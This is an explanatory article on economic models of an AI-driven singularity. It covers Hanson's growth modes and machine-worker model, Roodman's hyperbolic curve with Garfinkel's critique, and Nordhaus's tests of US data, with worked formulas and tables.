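# Economic models of a singularity: Hanson's growth modes, Nordhaus's tests and later explosive-growth models

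## What is an economic singularity, and has growth jumped before?

An economic singularity is a sharp and lasting acceleration of economic growth caused by information technology or artificial intelligence (AI). The idea comes from computer science, where the mathematician Irving Good argued in 1965 that a machine able to surpass people in every intellectual activity could also design better machines than people can, leading to an "intelligence explosion". His argument was about machines' abilities, and a few economists have since tried to work out what would happen to output, wages and investment. Robin Hanson (1998), in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, asked what a technology would have to do to make the whole economy grow as fast as computing power does. William Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, described a boundary beyond which growth rises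 steeply as improvements in computing spread through the economy. Both papers treat the singularity as a change in economic growth, which statisticians already measure, so one can check whether growth has ever behaved like that before.

The world economy now doubles about once in a generation. According to David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), world output doubled between 2000 and 2019, a growth rate of 3.7 percent a year.

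### Three patterns of acceleration

In the mildest pattern, growth jumps from one steady rate to a higher one, for example from 3 percent a year to 30 percent. Output then doubles at shorter but still regular intervals.

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, define two stronger patterns. In a "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but both the rate and output remain finite at every date. If growth starts at 3 percent and the rate doubles every 20 years, it reaches 96 percent after a century. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite on a particular date. This happens if the growth rate is proportional to the size of the economy, which economists call hyperbolic growth. If growth starts at 3 percent, the first doubling of output takes about 17 years, the next about 8 and the next about 4, and infinitely many doublings fit into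 about 33 years. No economy can produce infinite output, so the equation must stop describing the world by that date.

Authors also differ on how fast growth must be to qualify. Nordhaus's threshold is 20 percent a year, at which output doubles in 3.8 years. Tom Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, uses 30 percent, a doubling in 2.6 years. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) requires world output to exceed its previous peak by 30 percent within a year, so that a rebound from a crash does not count. Hanson describes the change by the economy's new doubling time, which in his forecasts ranges from a few years down to days, and sets no percentage threshold.

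### Three terms from production theory

A production function is a rule for calculating output from inputs. For a bakery, it would give the number of loaves baked per day from the number of ovens and bakers. The most common version, the Cobb-Douglas function, is Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), where Y is output, K capital, L labour and A the level of technology.

The capital share is the part of income that goes to the owners of capital instead of to workers. If a taxi firm takes 100 dollars in fares, pays its drivers 60 and leaves 40 for the owner of the cars, its capital share is 40 percent.

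The elasticity of substitution measures how easily buyers or firms swap one thing for another when relative prices change. If butter becomes 10 percent more expensive relative to margarine and households cut their ratio of butter to margarine by about 20 percent, the elasticity is about two, and butter's share of their spending falls. If they cut the ratio by only 5 percent, the elasticity is about one half, and butter's share rises. Economists call goods with an elasticity above one gross substitutes and those with an elasticity below one gross complements. Much of the later argument depends on this number, because Nordhaus holds that ever-cheaper computing can produce unbounded growth only if information substitutes easily for other inputs in production.

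### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson bases his case that growth can jump on very long-run history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output from two million BC to 2000. The paper has several versions, and the figures here come from the May 2000 revision unless another is named.

Nobody recorded output for most of that time. Hanson's main source was *Estimating World GDP, One Million B.C. – Present* (1998), by the economic historian J. Bradford DeLong, who multiplied population figures from the economist Michael Kremer by estimates of income per person. Usable income estimates began only in 1820, so DeLong inferred earlier incomes from population growth. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, one extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about 1,165 dollars more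 income per person, in 1990 international dollars, and he applied that relation to earlier periods. For the year 1, the method gives 170 million people at 109 dollars each, or 18.5 billion dollars. The premodern output series therefore mostly tracks population, which rises a hundredfold in his table from 10,000 BC to 1500, while income per person rises by about half.

DeLong also adjusted the modern part of the series. About three-quarters of present spending goes on kinds of goods that did not exist in 1800, so he multiplied the growth in income per person since then by a further factor of four, a step he called somewhat arbitrary. This adds about 0.7 percentage points a year to growth over those two centuries. Hanson used the adjusted series but replaced its three oldest population figures with two newer ones, about 10,000 people at two million BC and half a million at 750,000 BC. His growth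 rate for the hunting era depends only on those two figures and the estimate for 10,000 BC.

Hanson's simplest model adds up several quantities, each growing at its own constant rate. The slowest dominates at first because it starts largest, and faster ones overtake it in turn. A sum of four terms fits the series with an average error of 1.8 percent, compared with 10 percent for the best hyperbolic curve, which went to infinity in 2004. But one of the four terms, with a doubling time of 58 years, had no obvious historical meaning and seemed only to smooth the passage from farming to industry. Hanson therefore preferred a model with three terms and an adjustable transition between them, which has as many free parameters as the four-term sum and a slightly smaller error, 1.7 percent.

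| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over previous mode | Growth during the mode | Transition power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | 550 million BC | – | about 16 doublings | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150-fold | 8.9 doublings | – |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250-fold | 7.6 doublings | 2.4 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | AD 2020 | about 140-fold | over 9.2 doublings | 0.094 |

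The row for brains is based on fossils and does not measure output. Hanson included it to show what was growing before humans existed.

The transition power, a, is the exponent in a constant-elasticity-of-substitution formula that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). At a = 1 this is the plain sum. As a becomes very large, it approaches whichever mode is bigger, so the economy switches at once. The economy's growth rate is a weighted average of the two modes' rates, with a weight of y^a / (x^a + y^a) on the new one. Under the fitted values, farming's weight climbed from 10 to 90 percent in about 2,400 years, less than three of its own doubling times, while industry's takes about 430 years, or 68 of its doubling times.

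Hanson is mistaken that at a = 0, the other end of the scale, the formula becomes x times y and the growth rates add. As a falls towards zero, x^a + y^a tends to 2 while the outer power grows without limit, so the expression diverges. If each term has a weight of one half, the limit is the square root of xy, and the growth rates are averaged. This mistake does not affect the fit. Hanson also calls modes complements whenever a is below one, but the elasticity of substitution is 1/(1−a), which is 1.1 for industry, so farming and industry are still weak substitutes by the usual definition.

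Hanson suggests that the faster modes did not start earlier because each can work only once the economy reaches some minimum size, density or technical level.

### From three transitions to a forecast

Hanson forecast the next mode by assuming that it would resemble earlier ones in how much faster it is than its predecessor and how much the economy grows before it arrives. The industrial mode's doubling time is 6.3 years, or about 329 weeks. Dividing this by each of the three past speed-ups gives doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks for the next mode. At 2.3 weeks, output would grow more than six-million-fold in a year.

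The timing is much less certain. If industry lasted for as many doublings of output as hunting or farming did, the next mode should have arrived in 1976 or 1996. Using the brain-size era instead gives 2072. Counting doublings of each mode's own term, rather than of total output, gives 2067, 2075 or 2120. In Hanson's example of what an arrival might look like, the new mode raises the growth rate by a barely noticeable 6 percent of its previous value in 2041, and within six years the economy grows by a larger factor than it had since two million BC.

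Hanson called the agreement among the three speed estimates remarkably precise, but three is a small sample, and one of the estimates compares human output with the brains of extinct animals. In *A note on historical economic growth*, published on Cold Takes, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky accepts the extrapolation as a reasonable best guess but sees no very strong reason to expect growth modes to follow any particular pattern.

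Hanson's wording changed between versions. The May 2000 text gives a doubling time "measured in weeks, not years", while the abstract of the December 2000 version has "days, not years". Because two weeks is fourteen days, the estimate may have changed less than the units suggest. The May text also says the world economy "will likely see" a dramatic change within the next century, whereas the December abstract says only that the record "weakly suggests" a mode with such fast growth might appear.

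### How the forecasts have fared

Hanson checked both models by refitting them to data up to 1900. The four-term sum predicted 35-fold growth over the twentieth century, close to the 37-fold growth in the series. The three-mode model he preferred predicted only 22-fold growth, because it placed the arrival of industry in 2060 instead of 2020. Its estimate of industry's doubling time was 6.4 years, almost unchanged. He concluded that the method estimates growth rates better than transition dates.

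The years since 2000 offer a further test of the model. The two modes carry equal weight in 2020, so growth that year should be about 5.5 percent, half of industry's rate. It should approach the full rate of about 11 percent a year, which corresponds to the table's 6.3-year doubling time, only over centuries. Hanson made the same point in 2004 in *The Next Really Big Enormous Thing*, describing an economy slowly approaching its true industrial doubling time.

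Even the milder forecast has been too high. For 2000 to 2019, the fit implies growth of a little over 5 percent a year, but recorded growth was 3.7 percent, or about 4.4 percent with an allowance for new goods at DeLong's rate. The model also predicts a slight rise in growth. Without the new-goods adjustment, growth instead fell slightly, from 4.0 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 in DeLong's series to the recorded 3.7 percent.

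Hanson made bolder projections about the next growth mode. In *Long-Run Growth Trends*, a mailing-list post, Hanson (1998) suggested that the economy could move within about 50 years, or by about 2048, to a doubling time between one month and four years. The May 2000 paper cited predictions by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil that computers might replace most human labour in roughly the mid-2020s. It added that in formal models, including Hanson's own, the doubling time would then fall to about a year. Doubling in one year means growth of 100 percent, and doubling in two years means about 41 percent a year. World growth in the mid-2020s has remained in single digits.

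### The hyperbolic reading

The same history can support a different curve. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* found in DeLong's data that growth rates rise roughly in line with the size of the economy, which would make the agricultural and industrial revolutions episodes in one long acceleration. The fullest statement of this view is Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*. Its core is one equation for the growth rate g:

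g = s × Y^B

Here Y is world output and s is a constant. Growth is exponential if B is zero, and the growth rate rises with output if B is positive. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, using output since 10,000 BC. At that value, each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 46 percent.

Any positive B leads to infinity at a finite date. Since growth is the change in output divided by output, the equation says dY/dt = s × Y^(1+B). Its solution from a starting level Y₀ is Y = (Y₀^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B), which becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero. That happens at t = Y₀^(−B)/(sB). Because today's growth rate is g₀ = s × Y₀^B, the waiting time simplifies to

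t = 1 / (B × g₀)

With B = 0.55 and growth of 3 percent, this is 1/(0.55 × 0.03), or about 61 years. The first doubling would take 19 years, and each later doubling would take about two-thirds as long as the one before.

Roodman's median date is much earlier, 2047, give or take 16 years. By the simple formula, an explosion 28 years after 2019 would require present growth of about 6.5 percent. His full model adds random shocks and depreciation, so the comparison is rough, but it indicates that the fitted curve runs well above the world's current growth. If growth stays at 3 percent, the simple formula always puts the explosion 61 years ahead, so the date keeps receding. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a similar curve to population and got an explosion date of Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1 percent a year in 1968 and had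 fallen by half by 2020.

Roodman read the infinity as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest, and that it could speed up greatly, most plausibly through AI, or collapse. He did not expect output to become literally infinite. He gave the curve some weight because economic theory can explain accelerating growth. One person's use of an idea does not stop another from using it, so if doubling labour and capital doubles output, doubling labour, capital and technology together more than doubles it. If output feeds back into all three inputs, growth accelerates. Standard models produce steady growth only when the modeller assumes that some input, such as population, grows at a fixed rate of its own.

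### One long acceleration or separate jumps?

In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel challenged the evidence for the hyperbolic curve. He traced Kremer's population figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC, which DeLong also used, to a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. The better-grounded archaeological series he examined, if anything, weakly contradicted steady acceleration. Growth certainly rose in the centuries around the Industrial Revolution, but he found almost no evidence that this continued an older trend, and a single transition fits at least as well. He also thought Kremer's explanation overstated the role of innovation in premodern growth.

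The objection about data is hard to answer, and it weakens the case for Hanson's farming mode as much as for Roodman's curve. In a comment on Garfinkel's post, the AI researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a 50% error in the population estimate for the year 1 would be enough to erase the apparent acceleration between antiquity and 1500. He still disputed Garfinkel's conclusion, because the best remaining data begin in 1500 and show growth plainly accelerating. Three separate exponentials also need more parameters, which should give a closer fit in any case. Hanson's preferred model has eight parameters, and Roodman's has four.

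Roodman replied that Garfinkel had tested too narrow a claim, that growth is proportional to output (B = 1). A B of 0.55 is a weaker relation but still leads to infinity. Roodman conceded much of the case for separate jumps, and his own tests also suggest them. When he fitted the model to data up to 1700 and simulated forward, actual output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of the simulated paths. Repeating the exercise put 1870 and 1913 above the 90th percentile, while all four observations since 1990 were low. A model of smooth acceleration with random noise should not miss in the same direction several times in a row. The nineteenth century looks like a break with the past, and recent growth looks slower and steadier than the trend.

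The choice between the two readings matters less for the future than one might expect because, as Roodman points out, Hanson's series of jumps also ends in a singularity if each jump leads to another, faster one. The historical case for a singularity would fail if, as in Garfinkel's reading, there was a single transition with nothing after it, and the record cannot rule that out.

In *Singularity: The Trendline Argument*, Hanson (1998) called the historical trend the strongest case he had heard for something like a singularity, but said he would be much more confident if he had a theoretical model of the next change. His first guess at the mechanism was that economic growth is limited by how fast the labour force can grow, and that machines able to do human work would remove this limit.

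## What does Hanson's model say happens when machines can do human jobs?

Hanson turned this guess into a formal model in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which other writers date to 1998 or 2001. He wanted to reconcile the claim that machines have mostly raised wages so far with the prediction by some economists, including John Maynard Keynes and Wassily Leontief, that machines would eventually replace most workers. In his account both can be true, because a machine that does one job well takes that job from a person but makes the other jobs more valuable. Wages rise while machines do few jobs and can fall once they do most of them.

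### Why machine workers appear only when computers are cheap

Hanson starts from a Cobb-Douglas function with computers as a separate input:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Here M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, including roads, factories and workers' education. Hanson assumes that the three exponents add up to less than one, so doubling all the inputs produces less than double the output. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, rebuild the model with land as a further input. Nobody can produce more land, which would explain why output less than doubles.

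Labour is L = H + U, where H is human workers and U is machines intelligent enough to replace them. Both kinds of computer, M and U, have the same price P, which falls at a steady rate. Hanson fixes the growth of population and technology in advance, which makes this an "exogenous" growth model.

At first, U is zero. Suppose a computer costs a million dollars. A firm may buy one for calculations that no team of clerks could finish, but not to replace a clerk who earns 30,000 dollars a year. As the price falls, firms buy more computers for calculation and each extra one adds less, while economic growth raises the clerk's wage. Eventually a computer earns as much in the clerk's job as in any other, and investors begin to buy machine workers. This doesn't require a new invention at that point because, as Trammell and Korinek point out, machines able to replace people could have been feasible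 all along but too expensive.

### Growth before and after

If computer prices fall at a constant rate d, output grows at the steady rate

g = (t + h × n + c × d) / (1 − β − c)

where t is the growth of general technology and n is the growth of the human population. The other two letters are exponents: h belongs to work that only people do, and c to work that computers do. Before machine intelligence, h = α and c = γ. Afterwards, h is zero and c = α + γ, because labour has become something that computers supply.

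In Hanson's example, α is 0.25, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.02. The value for labour looks low because he counts education as capital. Population grows 1.5 percent a year and technology 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of about 34.7 percent a year.

Before: (0.01 + 0.25 × 0.015 + 0.02 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 0.0207 / 0.48 = 4.3 percent

After: (0.01 + 0.27 × 0.347) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 0.104 / 0.23 = 45 percent

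The doubling time falls from 16 years to 18 months. A continuous growth rate of 45 percent raises output by 57 percent over a year, well above the thresholds that Nordhaus and Davidson use.

The numerator of the fraction grows fivefold because falling computer prices now make labour cheaper as well as calculation. The denominator reflects how much growth leads to further growth, and it is smaller when that effect is stronger. Extra output can now buy extra workers, which strengthens the effect and roughly halves the denominator, doubling the result again.

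Some jobs may stay with people, for example because customers see being served by a human as a sign of status. If such jobs keep an exponent of 0.05, growth is 31 percent a year and output doubles every 27 months.

### Wages, machines and the owners of capital

Once investors buy machine workers, a person can earn no more than it costs to use a machine for the same work. That cost is the interest on the machine's price plus the value it loses as newer machines get cheaper. Suppose a machine worker costs 100,000 dollars and loses value at 35 percent a year, and interest is 50 percent a year, as it might be in an economy growing this fast. Using the machine costs 85,000 dollars a year, so that is also the wage. Two years later the machine costs 50,000 dollars and the wage is 42,500. As long as the interest rate holds steady, wages halve every two years, as computer prices do.

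The number of machine workers grows faster than output. In a Cobb-Douglas economy, the total earnings of labour, human and machine, stay a fixed share of output, so they grow 45 percent a year. Earnings per worker fall by 35 percent a year, so the number of workers must grow by about 80 percent a year, doubling every ten months. Hanson calls this Malthusian, after Thomas Malthus's argument that population growth pushes living standards down to subsistence. If machines cost less to sustain than people do, wages could fall below what a person needs to live.

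People can still grow richer on average. Output per human rises by more than 40 percent a year, and if people together keep a constant fraction of all capital, including machine workers or the debts those machines owe, their income grows at the same rate. But someone who owns nothing has only a wage, which falls.

*The Economic Implications of Intelligent Machines* (2009) calls Hanson's optimistic growth result "quite counterintuitive". It may seem so partly because everything produced in the model is either consumed or invested, so a collapse in wages moves spending from workers to owners without reducing the total.

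Reserving some jobs for people would change the wage result more than the growth result. If the exponent on human labor dropped at once from 0.25 to 0.05, wages would fall by four-fifths. They would then rise with output per person and return to their old level in about five and a half years.

### When technology improves with experience

Hanson also tried a version in which progress depends on production itself. Technology improves as a power φ of all past output, and computer prices fall as a power ψ of all past computer production. Steady growth becomes

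g = h × n / (1 − β − φ − c / (1 − ψ))

He chose φ = 0.23 and ψ = 0.89, which reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling time. The denominator is then about 0.087. If machines take over a small share of human work, so that h falls from 0.25 to 0.241 and c rises by the same 0.009, the last term grows by about 0.081 and the denominator shrinks to less than 0.006. The doubling time drops to 13 months. In the exogenous model, the same change shortens it only from 16 years to 14. At h = 0.24 the denominator is negative and no steady growth path exists, so growth keeps accelerating.

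These figures are sensitive to the values of φ and ψ. With both rounded to two decimals, as printed above, the answer is 15 months instead of 13. The choice of ψ is also based on the assumption that production experience caused the entire historical fall in computer prices. If something else, such as basic science, caused part of it, the feedback is weaker and machines would have to take over more work before runaway growth began. Newer models replace this general learning effect with an explicit account of how AI might automate research.

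### Machines that take over jobs one by one

In the simplest model, computers can suddenly do every human job equally well. Hanson's more realistic version has a continuum of jobs, ranked by how many computers it takes to replace one person. Computers do all the jobs below a border, and people do the rest. As computers get cheaper, the border moves up, and growth speeds up gradually as they take over more of the work.

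In Hanson's example, machines go from doing 25 percent of jobs to doing 75 percent. At the border between human and machine jobs, a person costs as much as the machines needed to replace them. Replacing a person takes three times as many machines at the new border as at the old one, so the wage must triple relative to the price of a machine. But people's share of jobs falls from three-quarters to one-quarter, which cuts the wage to a third of its former level relative to output per person. Both conditions hold only if output per person rises ninefold relative to the price of a machine. This takes four years, in which computer prices fall fourfold and output per person grows about 22 percent a year, or 2.25-fold in total. Wages end up a quarter lower, even though output per person has more than doubled.

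Hanson assumes the 22 percent figure rather than deriving it. If the economy instead grew at 2.8 percent a year, its rate in his model before machine intelligence, the shift would take just under six years. The spread of human advantage affects the length of the shift more. If the factor between the two borders were 100 instead of three, the shift would take about 15 years at 2.8 percent growth.

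Wages in the long run depend on the hardest jobs. If some fixed number of machines can replace a person in any job, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices. If the number needed rises without limit as jobs get harder, and rises quickly enough, wages can keep rising. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) reaches a similar result, in which wages grow while capital accumulates faster than automation advances, and collapse if automation is faster. The last version of Hanson's model separates hardware, software and education, and the pattern stays the same.

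### Which assumptions are conservative?

Hanson calls his estimate conservative mainly because he assumes that technology does not improve faster when the economy grows faster, and that doubling all inputs less than doubles output. Growth is faster in the learning variant, which drops the first assumption. To test the second, Hanson raised all three exponents by 20 percent and slowed general technology to keep growth before machine intelligence unchanged. The later doubling time fell to less than six months. In Trammell and Korinek's version, removing land makes the growth rate rise without limit.

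However, a Cobb-Douglas function favors growth in another way, because it assumes that other inputs can always make up for scarce land. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz in which land is hard to replace, so it eventually limits output and landowners receive nearly all income.

The steady growth rate does not depend on Hanson's assumptions that firms build capital instantly and that it never wears out, though both seem seriously exaggerated. A fixed construction delay or a fixed rate of wear raises the return that investors need, but only a change in that return over time would alter the formula's result. With delays, however, the economy could take much longer to reach the new rate than the model implies. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, expect AI to affect output with "long and variable lags". They consider growth above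 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline.

Perfect substitution is not a conservative assumption. Jones (2026) argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that growth accelerates only after the vast majority of "weak links" have been automated, because people must still decide, for instance, which hypothesis a fast computer should test. Hanson's model also allows for human jobs, but they limit growth less because their share of output stays at 0.05 however scarce human work becomes. If human and machine work were gross complements, that share would rise and slow growth further. Even when they are good but imperfect substitutes, more machines raise wages, which is why Nordhaus's wage result is the opposite of Hanson's.

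The estimate depends most on the price of machine workers. Hanson gives the doubling times in the first three rows of the table below, and the last three rows follow from his equations.

| Change to Hanson's example | Growth after machine intelligence | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 18 months |
| Human jobs keep an exponent of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| Exponents 20 percent higher, technology slower | about 150% | under 6 months |
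| Computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 2.8 years |
| Only ordinary computers keep getting cheaper | 7.4% | 9.4 years |
| No computers get cheaper | 4.3% | 16 years |

If computer prices stopped falling, replacing every human worker with machines would raise growth only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent. If ordinary computers kept getting cheaper but machine workers did not, growth would reach 7.4 percent and wages would stagnate instead of falling. Trammell and Korinek also derive this wage result. The second case is realistic for physical work, because a robot's motors and joints may not get cheaper as fast as its processor. Growth therefore jumps tenfold only if machine workers replace people and then keep getting cheaper as fast as computer hardware.

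### Machine intelligence as the next growth mode

Hanson combined this model with his history of growth modes in *Economics Of The Singularity*, published in IEEE Spectrum in 2008. He argued that an improvement in one small sector could not speed up the whole economy much. Even radical nanotechnology would mainly cut the cost of capital for manufacturing, which was then less than 10 percent of US output. Wages made up about two-thirds of income in rich countries, so he thought machines that could replace human labour were the most likely cause of the next jump in growth.

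In the essay, Hanson compares human jobs to land and machine jobs to a rising ocean. Usually the water covers a little more land each year, but if many jobs lie at about the same height, a small further rise floods them all. Hanson expected this to happen if the cheapest intelligent machines were whole brain emulations, which are computer simulations of particular human brains, because the emulations' abilities relative to people's would be similar across most jobs.

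Hanson gave three reasons why growth would then accelerate. Factories can make machine workers faster than people can raise and educate children, which alone "could easily double or quadruple growth rates". The cost of workers would fall as fast as the cost of computing, and heavier use of computers would speed up their improvement. He also restated his growth-mode forecast, now as a doubling time of between a week and a month. His exogenous model does not support so short a time, because computer prices would have to halve about every five weeks for output to double every month with the exponents of his example.

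Hanson later gave a simpler argument for very fast growth in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated reply to questions from an online magazine. By his estimate, a typical factory needs only a few months to turn out goods worth its own construction cost. If factories could manufacture workers too, the whole economy could double at a similar pace. He set aside the diminishing returns in his formal model because he thought an AI economy would have plenty of room to grow before it ran short of energy or raw materials.

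Hanson has left open whether current AI could cause the next transition. In a later post, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he called an economy dominated by AI the most likely cause, "perhaps" as brain emulations and perhaps in "more alien forms". In the magazine reply, he thought emulations were slightly more likely than systems based on large language models to reach human level first. His median date for human-level AI was about 2150, and he was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years, because AI still earned a tiny and slowly rising fraction of world income. His examples of recent AI were GPT-3 and DALL-E, early text and image generators. By September 2026, Moll and Imas had written that the explosion in capabilities predicted by technologists was already happening, despite their doubts about double-digit growth.

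## Do Nordhaus's tests show growth approaching a singularity?

Hanson's jump in growth depends on machines that replace workers completely. Nordhaus, a Yale economist and Nobel laureate, asked what happens if information technology only partly replaces other inputs, and whether US data show this happening. He released his analysis as a working paper in 2015, revised it in 2017 and published it in the *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics* in 2021.

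### Why cheap computing is not enough

The cost of a standard computation fell by 53 percent a year between 1940 and 2014, yet economic growth did not speed up. Nordhaus explained that people need food and other goods as well as information, and that production also needs labour, energy and materials. Cheaper information therefore transforms growth only if its elasticity of substitution with these other goods and inputs is above one. Otherwise the share of spending that goes to information shrinks, and further improvements eventually stop affecting growth.

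Substitution can happen in what consumers buy or in how firms produce. The consumer side builds on the economist William Baumol's argument that industries with slow productivity growth become relatively expensive and absorb more and more spending, which slows overall growth. In the opposite case, which Nordhaus called "growth euphoria", people move their spending towards goods that improve quickly, and growth rises.

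Suppose people buy only information, whose productivity grows 10 percent a year, and handicrafts, whose productivity doesn't grow. The ratio of spending on information to spending on handicrafts changes each year by

(σ − 1) × (10% − 0%)

where σ is the elasticity. At σ = 1.25 the ratio rises 2.5 percent a year. Information eventually takes nearly all spending, and consumption growth approaches 10 percent but cannot exceed it. Nordhaus counted this as a possible singularity in 2015. In the 2017 revision he wrote that only substitution in production could make growth rise without limit.

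### How growth accelerates in production

On the production side, Nordhaus's model has two inputs, labour and information capital. All other inputs are counted as labour. A production function with a constant elasticity shows how the model works:

Y = [a × (AK)^ρ + (1 − a) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the quantity of capital and A its quality, so AK is effective capital. The constant a sets the relative importance of effective capital and labour. Suppose A grows at a constant rate h while labour stays fixed.

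If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so the capital term shrinks towards zero as AK grows. Output then approaches a fixed multiple of labour, and growth stops. If σ equals one, the function is Cobb-Douglas and growth settles at a steady rate, which is 5 percent when h is 10 percent and the capital share is one-third.

If σ is above one, the capital term grows until labour hardly matters. Output becomes proportional to effective capital, Y = cAK, where c is a constant. If people save a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of capital wears out each year, capital grows at sY/K − δ. Since Y/K is now cA, output grows at

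g = h + s × c × A − δ

A grows exponentially, so the growth rate has no upper limit. For example, suppose h is 10 percent, saving is 20 percent, wear is 5 percent, and a unit of capital produces half a unit of output a year. Growth is then 10 + 10 − 5 = 15 percent. Seven years later, A has doubled and growth is 25 percent. Growth reaches 45 percent after another seven years and 85 percent after seven more. This is a Type I explosion, since output stays finite at every date.

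Nordhaus simulated the model with an elasticity of 1.25 and capital improving 10 percent a year. Growth was modest for decades, crossed his 20 percent threshold when the capital share reached about 80 percent, and passed 200 percent a year, the top of his chart, after about 70 years. Slower improvement in capital delays the explosion greatly.

### Why wages soar here but fall in Hanson's model

In Nordhaus's simulation, wage growth reaches 200 percent a year in year 80. Workers and capital are imperfect substitutes, so each worker becomes more productive as effective capital accumulates. In the function above, wages are proportional to output per worker raised to the power 1/σ, which is 0.8. If output per worker rises 32-fold, wages rise 16-fold, so labour's share of income halves. Workers end up far richer than before, even though they receive almost none of total income.

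In Hanson's model a machine can do a person's whole job, so the wage cannot stay above the falling cost of the machine. Nordhaus divided labour into unskilled and skilled workers. If information capital replaces unskilled workers perfectly and skilled workers imperfectly, unskilled wages fall with the price of capital while skilled wages soar. His historical example was the "lightning calculators" of the nineteenth century, who could add several columns of figures at once and were in great demand until calculating machines arrived. He also considered the reverse, in which computers replace doctors and teachers, and skilled workers move into the unskilled jobs that remain.

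### The seven tests

In the 2015 working paper, Nordhaus derived seven predictions and compared them with US data.

| Prediction | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts towards goods that improve quickly | Shifts in spending lowered consumption growth by about 0.1 points a year | Negative |
| Productivity growth rises | Total factor productivity grew 1.3 percent a year in 1949–2014, with a slight downward trend | Negative |
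| The capital share rises | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive, about 100 years away |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Prices relative to wages fell 1.4 percent a year in 1960–1990, 1.5 in 1990–2000 and 0.5 in 2000–2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell 0.5, 1.2 and 0.2 percent a year over the same three periods | Negative |
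| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6 percent in 1960 to 10.1 percent in 2012 | Positive, over 100 years away |
| Wage growth rises | Real pay grew 1.8 percent a year in 1960–1990, 2.0 in 1990–2000 and 1.1 in 2000–2013 | Negative |

For the first test, Nordhaus compared changes in price and spending across up to 90 categories of consumer goods since 1929. On average, a good whose relative price fell by 10 percent lost about 2 percent of its share of spending, so demand was inelastic. Information technology as a group took a rising share, but its six categories showed no consistent pattern.

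Nordhaus used the two positive tests to estimate how far away a singularity might be. He projected that the capital share, rising 0.47 points a year, would reach 80 percent around 2100, give or take 20 years. At that rate, a share of about 40 percent in 2015 would take 85 years to double. But in his model the share rises faster as growth accelerates, so a straight-line projection probably gives too late a date. He also warned that he did not know why the share had risen. Other economists attributed much of the increase to housing or measurement error, neither of which is related to computers.

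Nordhaus extended the 1960–2012 growth rate for information capital and found that its share of all capital would not reach 80 percent within a century. With the figures in the table, it would reach 80 percent around 2150. Most of the recent increase came from software and research. Information equipment's share of all capital fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012.

He concluded that the singularity was "not near", but called the conclusion tentative and suggested that others keep repeating the tests.

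### How reliable are the tests?

The 2017 revision has six tests, all on the production side. Nordhaus removed the tests of capital prices and wages, and added a test of the elasticity of substitution and a check for mismeasured productivity. Four of the six tests were negative or ambiguous, and the same two as before were weakly positive.

The elasticity of substitution matters most in the theory, but economists have not been able to estimate it precisely. Published estimates for capital and labour ranged from 0.7 for US manufacturing to about 1.25. Nordhaus's own estimate for 1948–2014 was 1.08 if technology favours neither input, and 0.66 if it may steadily favour one of them. Only the first value allows a singularity. For information capital, he found elasticities mostly above one since 1929, but only 0.6 for computers in 2000–2015.

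Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics were missing a productivity boom. Nordhaus replied that businesses bought 77 percent of information technology, so any gains should appear in those businesses' measured productivity. Consumers' purchases of it made up about 2.5 percent of GDP. If statisticians underestimated productivity growth in these products by 10 points a year, which he considered an upper bound, they would miss 2.5% × 10% = 0.25 points of economy-wide growth. In both versions of the paper, Nordhaus gives this figure as 0.025 points and concludes that the mismeasurement hardly matters, but the correct figure is about a fifth of average productivity growth.

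The 2015 paper has a similar error in its estimate of the value of free internet services. Nordhaus assumed that 245 million adults each spent half an hour a day online for personal purposes, at a net value of 9 dollars an hour. That comes to about 400 billion dollars a year, three times his figure of 135 billion. Spread over 20 years, it adds about 0.1 points to annual growth instead of his 0.04. Even with both corrections, the missing growth is below 0.4 points a year, far too little to hide an approach to 20 percent growth. In the revision, Nordhaus also looked for faster productivity growth in industries that use information technology and found no general acceleration.

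The test of capital relative to output conflicts with Nordhaus's own model. Once output equals a constant c times effective capital, the ratio of effective capital to output stops rising and stays at 1/c. If capital isn't adjusted for quality, the ratio falls as fast as quality improves. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence against a singularity.

### Could growth jump without warning?

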